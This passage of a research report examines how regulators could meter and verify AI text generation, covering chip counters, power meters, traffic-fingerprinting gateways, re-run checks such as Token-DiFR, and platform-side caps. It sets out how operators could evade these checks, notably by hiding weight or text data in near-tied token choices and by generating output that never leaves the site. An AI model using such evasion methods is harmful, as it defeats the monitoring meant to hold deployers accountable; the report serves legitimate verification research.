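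A meter outside the building's equipment avoids the problem, since an inspector can clamp it onto the supply cable and seal it. The inspector would still have to find every cable and any generator on the site. Outside meters can also catch activity that chip readings miss. Rahman and Tajdari compared a desktop computer's chip readings with those from an ordinary smart plug. For normal jobs the chip's power reading was accurate, and the rest of the computer drew 68 to 80 watts. In some disguised runs the rest of the computer drew 180 to 230 watts, because the disguise took work that the chip's counters didn't record.

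Ansari describes three designs for metering computation inside the chip:

| Design | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Many small security blocks | Each block counts down a usage allowance and stops part of the chip when it runs out | The blocks lie exposed across the chip, with no common protective shell |
| Guarantee processor | A second processor in a tamper-proof enclosure checks everything that enters or leaves the AI chip | A single point of failure, and an unknown cost in speed |
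| Existing counters | New logic compares the chip's current counters with a licensed maximum | Designed for debugging, so easiest to defeat |

Ten thousand of the small blocks, with up to 40,000 transistors each, would use at most 400 million transistors, or half a percent of the number on an H100. Unlike a classifier, a usage allowance could restrict generation as well as measure it, but it would have the drawbacks of any limit based on FLOP.

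Ansari considers workload classification ready for use where the data centre cooperates, along with coarse power monitoring. On-chip metering still needs research and has no working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate that the leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop it, and that it would take another four years before enough of the new chips were in use. If the companies had started in April 2026, they would reach that point between late 2031 and 2034. In the meantime, Ansari suggests adapting the existing counters for domestic rules and reserving the guarantee processor for international agreements, where a government may be trying to cheat.

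Some of the necessary parts already exist for another purpose. A trusted execution environment is a sealed area of a chip that even the machine's owner can't read. It can also produce an attestation, a statement signed by the hardware about which software it is running. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, from MIRI, where Rahman works, notes that a user can then get verifiable information from the chip instead of relying on its operator. Ansari wrote in April that these environments didn't yet work across several AI chips at once. By June, Phala, a company in this business, reported running them on linked groups of B300 chips, though its paper also identifies a remaining trust gap in how the chips are connected.

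The same technology can hinder monitoring. An Anthropic paper on confidential inference explains that debugging features, including counters, are switched off inside a confidential computing environment because they could leak what it is computing. A data centre that sealed its chips to protect customers' prompts might therefore deprive a regulator of the readings a classifier needs, unless the monitoring software ran inside the sealed area. The regulator could still use a power meter on the supply cable.

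## Checking what a data-centre operator says it is running

A power meter shows how busy a data centre was, but not what it generated. To find that out, a regulator has to ask the operator, who may lie. The most detailed proposals for checking the operator's answer come from research on treaties between rival states, which would not trust each other's reports.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper published before peer review, divides the problem into two tasks. The verifier, such as a regulator or a foreign government, has to check that an operator's declared work is what the operator claims, and establish that there is no undeclared work in known or hidden data centres.

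The basic scheme for checking declared work has four steps:

1. The operator keeps a record of each job, including the model, prompts, outputs and settings.
2. A device on the network connection fingerprints everything that enters or leaves the site and sends the fingerprints to the verifier.
3. The verifier picks some fingerprints at random. The operator supplies the matching data to a small group of machines that both sides trust, and these machines repeat the computation.
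4. If the results don't match, the verifier investigates.

Baker and colleagues place these steps within a larger system of six layers, each of which could provide separate evidence.

| Layer | What it would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Log what the chip runs | Both sides must trust the chip, and old chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Intercept data passing between chips | The devices and the analysis need more development |
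| Sensors such as power meters | Check that declared work adds up to the activity measured | Needs trusted machines for re-running work |
| Whistleblower programmes | Encourage staff to report violations | Depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Let inspectors question staff | Staff may lie without detection |
| Intelligence services | Gather evidence by spying | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

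The three layers that rely on people could start soon, but Baker and colleagues expect that operators could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. They designed the system for work that uses thousands of chips for several months. With DeepSeek-R1, a deployer could generate a trillion tokens in a month on 55 B200s. An operation of that size would be far too small to attract attention, and the same job could also be hidden inside a much larger site.

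### Fingerprinting the traffic

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway device for the second step. The device computes a hash of the data, a short number that doesn't reveal the data but changes if anyone alters it. It would normally sit just inside the point where the data centre removes the internet encryption. The verifier receives only the hashes. The operator keeps the prompts and answers and can't replace them later, because the replacements would have different hashes.

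Neither side has to trust a processor supplied by the other. An optical splitter, a passive component that copies the light in a fibre, gives the operator a copy of everything sent to the verifier. The operator can therefore confirm that only hashes leave the site.

An operator might try to smuggle results out in places the hashes don't cover, such as spare fields in the packets' headers or the length of the gaps between packets. The device overwrites the spare fields with random values and releases packets on a fixed schedule. If one side alone chose the random values, it could hide messages in them, so each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two.

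The verifier doesn't need to check every record. If a share *p* of the records is false, the chance that *k* random checks find at least one of them is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

With 3,200 checks, the verifier has a 96% chance of detecting an operator that misreports 0.1% of its records, regardless of how many records there are. Suppose a site has 100,000 chips, and 55 of them send out a trillion undeclared tokens in a month. If those chips account for 0.055% of the records, 3,200 checks would have an 83% chance of finding at least one of their records, and about 5,900 checks would raise the chance to 96%.

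Operators would have to store prompts and answers for as long as the agreement required, which conflicts with the zero-retention contracts that some customers have with model providers. Services that stream answers also often wrap each token in about 200 bytes of formatting. With that formatting, a trillion tokens would fill about 200 terabytes, compared with four for the text alone. Cankaya and colleagues still consider the storage cost negligible for a large data centre.

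The gateway is only a design so far. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The scheme also works only if no data leaves the site by another route, so inspectors would have to rule out hidden cables and radio transmitters, and perhaps signals sent along the power lines.

### Why running the model again gives different text

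When trusted machines rerun the same model on the same prompt, their output often won't match the operator's, even if the operator is honest. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. On an AI chip, the order depends partly on how many other requests are in the batch. These tiny differences can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally likely. Because the model chooses each token based on the text so far, the rest of the output can then differ too.

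*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which researchers ran one prompt 1,000 times through the same software, always taking the most likely token, and got 80 different answers. Most services choose tokens partly at random, which adds far more variation.

Karvonen and colleagues' method, Token-DiFR, removes the deliberate randomness by fixing the seed, the starting value from which software generates random numbers. Two machines with the same seed draw the same numbers. The method then measures how far the operator's choices diverge from those of a trusted reference, allowing for small rounding differences.

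The trusted machine reads the prompt and the operator's whole answer at once and works out, for each position, which token it would have generated after the operator's text up to that point. A mismatch at one token therefore doesn't affect the comparison of the rest. Reading an answer this way is also typically three to five times as fast as writing a new one.

### Checking one token

A model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. One common sampling method adds a random number to each logit and picks the token with the highest total:

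total = logit + temperature × random number.

The temperature setting controls how much chance affects the choice of next word. Suppose the text so far is "The bridge was closed for", the temperature is 1, and three next words are plausible.

| Word | Logit on the trusted machine | Random number from the seed | Total on the trusted machine | Total on the operator's chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| repairs | 5.00 | 0.20 | 5.20 | 5.18 |
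| maintenance | 4.60 | 0.58 | 5.18 | 5.19 |
| winter | 3.10 | −0.40 | 2.70 | 2.71 |

The operator's chip wrote "maintenance", while the trusted machine would have written "repairs". Token-DiFR subtracts the trusted machine's total for the operator's word from its highest total:

5.20 − 5.18 = 0.02.

Rounding could easily explain such a small gap. If the operator had reported "winter", the gap would have been 2.50, which is much harder to explain. When both machines choose the same word, the score is zero. Token-DiFR caps very large scores so that a single odd token doesn't dominate the average.

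In the tests, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly, so a single token is weak evidence. The verifier therefore averages the scores of many tokens and compares the result with averages from runs known to be honest.

### How quickly the method detects a different model

Karvonen and colleagues tested three open-weight models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. They ran each one honestly on several hardware set-ups, then deliberately introduced errors, such as rounding the parameters to four bits. Token-DiFR detected the four-bit models within 300 output tokens, with an AUC above 0.999. AUC measures how well a test separates two groups, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

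Detection took longer when the honest runs came from different kinds of chip, because the verifier had to tolerate more variation. With this mix of chips, the test needed a few thousand tokens to detect four-bit rounding in the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. The average score also did not reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from the declared 1.0. Using the same kind of chip and software for the check solved this problem.

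Detecting a four-bit model matters because it can produce more tokens per chip than the 16-bit version. An operator could claim to have run the 16-bit model on all its chips, but actually run the four-bit version on fewer chips and use the rest for something else. A sample of a few thousand tokens should be enough to detect the substitution.

Companies may also want to use the method for their own quality control. Karvonen and colleagues mention an error in Anthropic's service that made its answers worse for weeks before the company found it.

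A matching result shows that the declared model generated the text, but not that the text was harmless. If the operator declares a spam job as ordinary customer traffic and runs the model correctly, the job will pass. To catch it, the verifier would also need to test the content, which would raise the privacy problems that hashing was meant to avoid.

### Hiding a message in permitted answers

An operator can exploit the tolerance for rounding to send a hidden message. Where two tokens are almost tied, it can choose one to signal a 0 and the other to signal a 1, encoding the message over many answers.

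*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in a different setting, where an attacker controls the machines that run a company's model and tries to send out the model's weights (its parameters) inside ordinary answers. The company logs every prompt, answer and seed, re-runs a random sample on a separate server, and investigates suspicious differences.

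With Qwen3-30B-A3B, the check limited the attacker to using less than 0.5% of the traffic's capacity for hidden data, at a false positive rate of 0.01%. This would slow the theft by a factor of at least 200, so stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

The false positive rate appears to apply to each token. If so, a verifier checking 3,200 honest answers of 1,000 tokens each would wrongly flag about 320 tokens. Investigating each one would be pointless, so the verifier would have to look for accounts or chips with unusually many flags. Rinberg and colleagues leave open how to combine flags, because that depends on how an attacker spreads the message.

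The guarantee also requires honest logs, a trusted server and a sample that the attacker can't predict. A company defending itself against a hacker may be able to provide all three. When the operator is the suspect, the verifier needs the gateway's fingerprints to check that nobody has changed the logs. The tests covered only ordinary generation, one token at a time, but many services now use speculative decoding.

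A small percentage can still be a lot of data at a very large site. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could leak about 40 megabits a second if each token carried 0.1 hidden bits. That is enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

The same channel could carry text. Qwen3-30B-A3B has a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens, so identifying one takes about 17 bits. At that rate, the site could hide about six trillion tokens a month in its ordinary answers, six times as many as in the trillion-token month. This is a worst case in which the operator manipulates every answer and an outside accomplice collects them all. A site that declared only a trillion tokens could hide about six billion more.

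Software that gives identical results every time would nearly close this channel, because the verifier could then demand an exact match. DeepSeek has released such software with its V4 models, apparently with little loss of speed. But the operator would have to record details such as which requests shared a batch, and the verifier would need the same hardware or an accurate simulation of it.

### What these checks show about volume

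If the records and fingerprints agree, the verifier can count the tokens that left the site using the operator's complete record, which it has tested at random. This count is much more precise than a ceiling based on power use.

The amount of data leaving the site is a poor substitute for this count. Sending the month's trillion tokens at 17 bits each takes only about 6.6 megabits a second, which an ordinary home internet connection can carry. Compression would reduce this further.

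*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes limiting the speed of connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast links among themselves but only a slow link to everything else. The slow link would be enough for text but not for the data that chips exchange during a large training run. The limit could therefore restrict training, but it is designed not to restrict text generation.

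Output that never leaves the site is a larger gap. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that their gateway doesn't directly prevent hidden work, only the removal of its results. A developer could use a model to write a trillion tokens of training text, train the next model on it in the same building, and delete the text without any of it crossing the outer boundary. The gateway would later record the new model's answers to customers, but these wouldn't show how much text went into its training.

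The same problem arises when agents' output stays on the site. Suppose a developer has thousands of agents write code, test it and comment on each other's work, all on machines behind the gateway. If the agents send their human supervisors a ten-page report each morning, the gateway fingerprints only the report.

Some internal use crosses the boundary, because the gateway treats the company's own network outside the data centre as external. It would therefore fingerprint answers sent to programmers in an office. Part of the three trillion tokens a day that Google's internal developer tools were processing in May 2026 would probably be visible this way. The hidden reasoning behind the answers might stay inside the data centre, but the operator would have to produce it for a re-run because the final answer depends on it.

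Network taps between the chips could detect some of this internal work, though Cankaya and colleagues leave the details to later research. The taps would probably reveal less about a model small enough to run on one chip, since it wouldn't need to send data between chips.

Another approach is to account for all the chip time. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an operator keep a register of what its chips did and let the verifier check the entries. The operator would then show that too few chip-hours are unaccounted for to allow a violation. This is difficult for inference because the same number of tokens can take very different amounts of chip time.

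Suppose a site has 107 GB300s and declares that it generated a trillion R1 tokens in a month. If it promised each user at least 67 tokens a second, it would have needed all 107 chips, according to the speeds given earlier. If its users accepted 12.5 tokens a second, 55 chips would have been enough, and the other 52 could have generated about 0.95 trillion undeclared tokens at the same speed. The verifier therefore needs to know how fast each user received tokens, and the arrival times of the fingerprints might help to show this.

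Monitoring would also have to cover every site where the model runs. Scher and Thiergart call this difficult and suggest using strong security to keep a model's weights inside one closely watched data centre. To find hidden data centres, they would rather track chips through the supply chain than search for buildings. They add that inspectors with physical access can often make up for missing technology.

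Staff may know about internal generation that taps do not record, which is one reason to include whistleblowers and interviews. However, generating a trillion tokens in a month on 55 chips might involve only a few people, leaving few potential witnesses.

### Attestation and zero-knowledge proofs

With attestation, the verifier would rely on the chip's signed statement about its software instead of re-running the work. If every chip on a site could run only approved software that counted tokens, the count would include output that never left the site. This is the main advantage of attestation over a gateway at the site's boundary.

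Ansari rates attestation for inference as near-term, roughly two to three years away. Google Cloud and NVIDIA already sell the main parts, but none of the four model providers in Ansari's review offers attestation through its model interface. An operator who owns the chips has more opportunity to attack them than a customer does. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough to withstand a well-resourced state, and Baker and colleagues warn that insecure chips may need replacing.

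A zero-knowledge proof can show mathematically that a particular model produced an output from a particular input, without revealing the model or the input. The verifier doesn't have to trust the operator's hardware. The proof covers only the output the operator submits, so it can't show that the operator generated nothing else.

Producing a proof for each token currently takes too much computation to be practical. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes about 2,646 seconds to produce a proof for one token from a model with seven billion parameters. At that speed, proofs for a trillion tokens would take 84 million years on one machine, or a month on about a billion machines.

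Sampling would help, but it would not be enough. The table compares the cost of checking 3,200 answers of 1,000 tokens each. For re-running, it assumes prompts of 2,000 tokens and the speed at which a GB300 processes input text when running R1.

| Method | Readiness | Cost | What the verifier has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-running a sample | The comparison software exists, but the gateway is only a design | About seven minutes of one GB300's time, plus the cost of the gateway and trusted machines | The trusted machines and the physical monitoring of the site |
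| Attestation | Two to three years on Ansari's scale | Possibly new chips | The chip, its maker and its protection against tampering |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Five to ten years on Ansari's scale | About 270 years on one machine, for a much smaller model than R1 | The cryptography |

### What Ansari's ratings can support

Fifteen of the twenty mechanisms in *Beyond Training* have a technical basis in commercial use, but none is adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state. Ansari rates seventeen as inadequate and three as partial: attestation, signed records of the tools a model uses, and rate limits.

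Ansari rated each mechanism's readiness on a four-step scale, from currently deployable to speculative, after examining the documentation of four providers. When the evidence was unclear, Ansari chose the less favourable rating. Ansari then separately rated each mechanism against twelve kinds of adversary, which combine three levels of capability with four roles: developer, deployer, user, and someone who retrains the model.

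Thirteen mechanisms are adequate against a user with few resources, but only three are adequate against a user with the resources of a state. A deployer with such resources is even harder to control because most of the mechanisms depend on its cooperation. For example, a token counter in the deployer's software is useless if the deployer changes the count.

Some of these ratings are more favourable than today's products justify. Ansari generally chose the strongest available version of each mechanism and assumed that providers would finish integrating attestation. The partial rating for rate limits also seems generous for a deployer that owns its machines, since it would set its own limits.

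A second rater independently assessed the readiness of seven mechanisms chosen at random. The two raters agreed on five and differed by one step on the other two, with the second rater more cautious both times. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.74 when small disagreements counted less than large ones and 0.53 when all disagreements counted equally. Seven mechanisms are too few to make either estimate precise.

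This check concerned readiness, so it does not directly support the count of seventeen inadequate mechanisms. Another researcher might well have counted fifteen or nineteen. The broader conclusion is easier to defend, because readers can see for themselves which mechanisms a dishonest deployer could switch off or falsify.

The count also doesn't apply to the scheme of fingerprints and re-runs, which isn't among the twenty mechanisms. Ansari mostly rated products that providers offer to their customers, whereas Cankaya and colleagues designed their gateway for an operator that might cheat. They don't yet know whether the gateway would hold up against a state, and they call for specialists in cybersecurity and physical security to try to defeat it.

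## Generation on hardware that no provider supervises

A deployer can also run an open-weight model on graphics cards from an ordinary shop, so no model provider or compute provider is involved and inspectors have no reason to visit. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute, explains that after publishing a model's parameters, the developer can't monitor every user, ban anyone or withdraw the model, and users can remove its safeguards.

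### How far open models lag behind closed ones

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Its measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines many benchmarks into one score. The gap was 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an earlier average, from October 2025, of about three months.

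AISI found that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. On short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On simulated networks, where a model must carry out a long attack by itself, it matched only Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. In October, Epoch AI put the cyber lag at six to seven months, using its own tests and the newer GLM-5.3. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

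These leading open models are too big for a home computer. Just storing the four-bit version of DeepSeek-R1, which is 335 gigabytes, would take eleven of the largest gaming cards, which have 32 gigabytes of memory each. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models small enough for one such card matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, a version of Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters, which DeepSeek had trained to reason, scored 61% on a test of difficult science questions, compared with 49% for GPT-4o a year earlier. Epoch AI warned that the lag in real use may be longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks.

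A small model can partly make up for its size by generating more text. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) cites a method that let a model with 4 billion parameters perform about as well as OpenAI's much stronger o3-mini by combining many attempts at the same problem. Someone with idle graphics cards and plenty of time can use such methods without paying for each token.

### What one graphics card can write

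In *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs*, Knoop and Holtmann (2026) tested NVIDIA's RTX 5090, a gaming card they price at $2,000. The card generated up to 6,894 output tokens a second when running Qwen3-8B at four bits per parameter, with prompts of a few hundred tokens and many requests at once. At that rate, one card would generate 17.9 billion tokens in 30 days, and 56 cards would generate a trillion.

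This is almost the same number as the 55 B200s needed for R1, because Qwen3-8B is a far smaller model. A deployer who needs only fluent short messages, not R1's abilities, can replace $337,000 of monthly rent with cards that cost $112,000. The next trillion tokens would cost only the electricity, about $1,500 at 12 cents a kilowatt-hour.

Longer prompts slow the card down a lot. The table uses the speeds and prices from Knoop and Holtmann, all for Qwen3-8B. The prices and power figures leave out the rest of the computer.

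| Card | Prompt length | Output per card (tokens a second) | Cards for the trillion-token month | Price of the cards | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | A few hundred tokens | 6,894 | 56 | $112,000 | 17 kW |
| RTX 5060 Ti | A few hundred tokens | 2,114 | 183 | $91,500 | 23 kW |
| RTX 5090 | 2,000 tokens | 1,683 | 230 | $460,000 | 75 kW |
| RTX 5090 | 8,000 tokens | 411 | 939 | $1.9 million | 331 kW |

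Most home users get much lower throughput from their cards because they send one prompt at a time. *Energy Efficiency of Locally Deployed LLMs* (2026) measured 57 tokens a second for a model with 7 billion parameters on an RTX 4060 Ti, an older mid-range card. At that speed, generating a trillion tokens in a month would take about 6,800 cards.

Reasoning also uses up capacity. Yang and Armour (2026), in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, ran 86 models on hardware ranging from one RTX 5090 to a server with eight H100s. Turning on a model's reasoning mode multiplied its energy use by about 3.7 on average. Tokens late in a long answer took two to five times as much energy as early ones. The speed for short prompts therefore wouldn't apply to a model that reasons at length.

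Their results also show that an electricity bill would be a poor guide to output. On the RTX 5090, one model used 23 times as much energy as another that wrote nearly the same number of tokens.

A deployer with 56 cards in separate desktop computers would draw roughly 21 kilowatts, including the 68 to 80 watts that the rest of each machine drew in tests by Rahman and Tajdari. That is about as much as eighteen American homes use, and a workshop or small office could easily use the same amount. If the cards were spread over 56 homes, each would add about a quarter to the household's electricity use. The text leaving each home would need about 0.12 megabits a second, a small fraction of an ordinary internet connection.

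With 8,000-token prompts, the operation would be harder to hide in one place. Its cards alone would use as much power as nearly 300 homes, and the deployer would need a suitable building and electricity supply. But an electricity company couldn't tell it from a cryptocurrency mine by its monthly consumption, and the deployer could divide the cards among several buildings. The monitoring built into chips would help only if gaming cards had it too and their owners couldn't switch it off.

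An influence campaign needs far less. One RTX 5090 could generate the 500 million tokens for the earlier example's million posts, including drafts, in about 20 hours, using 76 cents' worth of electricity.

### Networks of home computers

A deployer without enough graphics cards can also use other people's. Some networks send each job to a single home computer, and others split one large model across several machines.

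*A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) describes a market of the first kind and BeeNet, a live early version of it. A gateway sends each request to a home computer that already has the right model loaded. Lin and Zhang expect the first customers to be people with tasks such as translation, document summaries and data labelling, where a delay of a few seconds doesn't matter.

At BeeNet's published prices, a trillion output tokens would cost the customer $80,000, of which the card owners would get $56,000. Whether the owners make money depends on how many requests each card handles at once. Lin and Zhang assume a card that draws 350 watts, electricity at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, and three possible speeds:

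| Output per card (tokens a second) | Cards for the trillion-token month | Owner's pay per million tokens | Electricity per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3,859 | 5.6 cents | 7.8 cents |
| 400 | 965 | 5.6 cents | 1.9 cents |
| 1,600 | 242 | 5.6 cents | 0.5 cents |

Owners would lose money on every token at the lowest speed. At the highest speed, each would earn about $210 a month after paying for electricity if the card were always busy. The highest speed is an assumption, but it is close to what Knoop and Holtmann measured on an RTX 5090 with 2,000-token prompts.

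The customer also needs some assurance that a stranger's computer ran the requested model instead of a cheaper one. The market holds back each owner's earnings for a week, say, and re-runs a few randomly chosen jobs. An owner caught cheating loses everything held back. Cheating doesn't pay on average if

chance of an audit × chance that the audit detects cheating × earnings held back ≥ gain from cheating.

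The market holds back more money from busier owners, so it can audit a smaller share of their jobs. Lin and Zhang calculate that, with a 90% detection rate and a safety factor of two, about 0.32 audits per owner per day are enough, however many jobs the owner handles. For 242 owners, that is 77 a day. The scheme fails if audits wrongly flag too many honest owners. If honest owners will accept losing at most 1% of their income to such mistakes, audits can wrongly flag no more than about 0.9% of honest jobs.

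Like the re-runs proposed for data centres, these audits don't check what the text is for, and each of the 242 owners would see less than half a percent of the prompts. The gateway could limit volume more easily because it co-signs a receipt for every job, which records the amount of use. As long as one company runs the gateway, a regulator could ask it to cap customers, much as it could ask a model provider. But Lin and Zhang want to gradually hand record-keeping, auditing and payment over to the participants. The public log would still show how many tokens went to each customer's digital key, but one customer can create any number of keys.

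Splitting a large model across several homes is slower because the machines have to exchange much more than text. Each machine holds some of the model's layers and passes its intermediate results to the next. If the model represents each token with 7,000 numbers of 16 bits each, every handover transfers 14 kilobytes per token. At a trillion tokens a month, the traffic between two neighbouring groups of layers would be 43 gigabits a second, about 6,500 times as much as the finished text.

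If every home can upload 20 megabits a second, one chain of machines could pass on at most 179 tokens a second, so the job would take about 2,160 chains. Each chain would split R1 over eleven cards, before counting the memory needed for the key-value caches. The network would therefore need nearly 24,000 cards or more, and would be difficult to organise without being noticed.

Researchers are reducing this overhead. BloomBee, the system in *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization* (2026), compresses the intermediate results without losing information and uses speculative decoding. Speculative decoding needs fewer trips along the chain per token, which saves time because each trip crosses the internet several times. It saves time more than bandwidth, because the machines also send data for guesses that the model later rejects.

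*Parallax* (2025) describes a system that plans which volunteer machines should handle each request, using a global view that the earlier Petals network lacked. In tests on real volunteer machines, with models of up to tens of billions of parameters, it was faster than the existing systems. Those models are at least several times smaller than R1. For now, a deployer who wants a trillion cheap tokens would do better with small models that each fit on one card.

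### Limits where the output arrives

Platforms that receive AI output can still limit it when nobody can limit the machines that generate it. Ansari notes that retraining a model can remove its internal controls, but controls outside the model can persist. Goemans and colleagues recommend making society more resilient to AI misuse, alongside rules for developers and cloud companies. Three cases show different ways for a platform to do this.

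In September 2023, amid complaints about AI-written books, Amazon limited users of its self-publishing service, Kindle Direct Publishing, to three new titles a day. Amazon said it hadn't seen a spike in publishing and described the limit as protection against abuse. Users could ask for an exception. Amazon also began requiring them to tell it which books contained AI-generated material, but it didn't show this information to readers.

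The cap hardly affects human authors, but it still lets an account publish 90 titles in 30 days. At the 8,000-token speed in the table, one RTX 5090 could write about 10,700 books of 100,000 tokens in a month. Publishing them all would take 119 accounts, so the cap works only if Amazon can tell that the same person controls them. Because Amazon pays royalties, it can compare bank and tax details, which a free social network doesn't usually have. The cap didn't keep AI-written books out of the shop, and authors continued to complain of imitations of their work.

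Deezer, a French music-streaming service, looks for generated music instead of counting uploads per account. In January 2025 it reported receiving about 10,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, or 10% of all new music. A year later the figure was about 60,000, or 39%. Its software recognises traces that popular music generators leave in the sound. Deezer labels the tracks it detects, excludes them from automatic recommendations and editors' playlists, and withholds payment for fraudulent plays.

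These rules evidently didn't stop the uploads, perhaps because a distributor can send the same track to many services at once and Deezer is one of the smaller services. The rules may have done more to limit the effect on listeners and musicians. In late 2025, Deezer estimated that fully generated tracks made up about 0.5% of all listening and said that most plays of them were fraudulent, typically from programs that play songs to collect royalties. But with no comparison, it is hard to know how many people would have listened without the rules.

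Detection can also harm human musicians. Alongside 60,000 generated tracks a day, Deezer would receive about 94,000 others. If its software wrongly flagged 0.1% of those others, 94 tracks a day would lose their place in recommendations. The software might also miss tracks from a new kind of generator if it hasn't learned to recognise the traces they contain.

Even a small amount of AI-generated text burdened the curl project, which maintains a widely used program for transferring data. The project paid people who found security flaws, and in 2025 it received about two reports a week. In July of that year, its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, estimated that a fifth of the year's reports were AI-generated nonsense and that only about one in twenty described a real flaw. Several volunteers might spend hours on one report. The project asked reporters whether they had used AI and banned people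 who sent worthless reports. At the end of January 2026, it stopped paying for reports.

By April, Stenberg was saying that fewer reports were nonsense, but that the project received many more reports overall and the good ones took hours of his time every day. The end of the payments, better AI models, or both may explain this. Ending the payments also meant that honest researchers lost their reward, and a project that rejected all AI-assisted reports would now miss real flaws.

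### Limiting the source or limiting the receiver

A receiving platform can cap submissions without knowing where a text came from, so the same limit applies to an OpenAI customer, someone renting B200s and someone running a model on a gaming card at home. Such a cap can also match the harm more closely than a token limit. Even one extra report a day would have been a serious burden for the curl project, but generating it would have used too few tokens for a model provider to notice.

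If a social network limits each account to 20 posts a day, the influence campaign that cost 76 cents in electricity would need 1,667 accounts to publish its million posts within 30 days. Acquiring these accounts and keeping them active would probably cost far more than generating the text, and would give the platform many chances to link the accounts and find the campaign.

Platform rules must also suit human contributors. A news agency may have good reason to post hundreds of times a day, and a volunteer who translates public information may upload many documents at once. Platforms can grant them exceptions, but someone has to review the requests, and established organisations will usually find it easier to get approval. Each platform also has to set its own rules, so a deployer can move to the least strict one. A limit set by a large model provider would affect everything its customers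 publish using its models, on any platform.

Limits at the receiving end don't affect output that nobody publishes. A developer can use generated text to train another model, or a government can use a model to sort through recordings of its citizens, without uploading anything. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the updates. An attacker could do this in private, and the victim might be the first outsider to receive any of the output.
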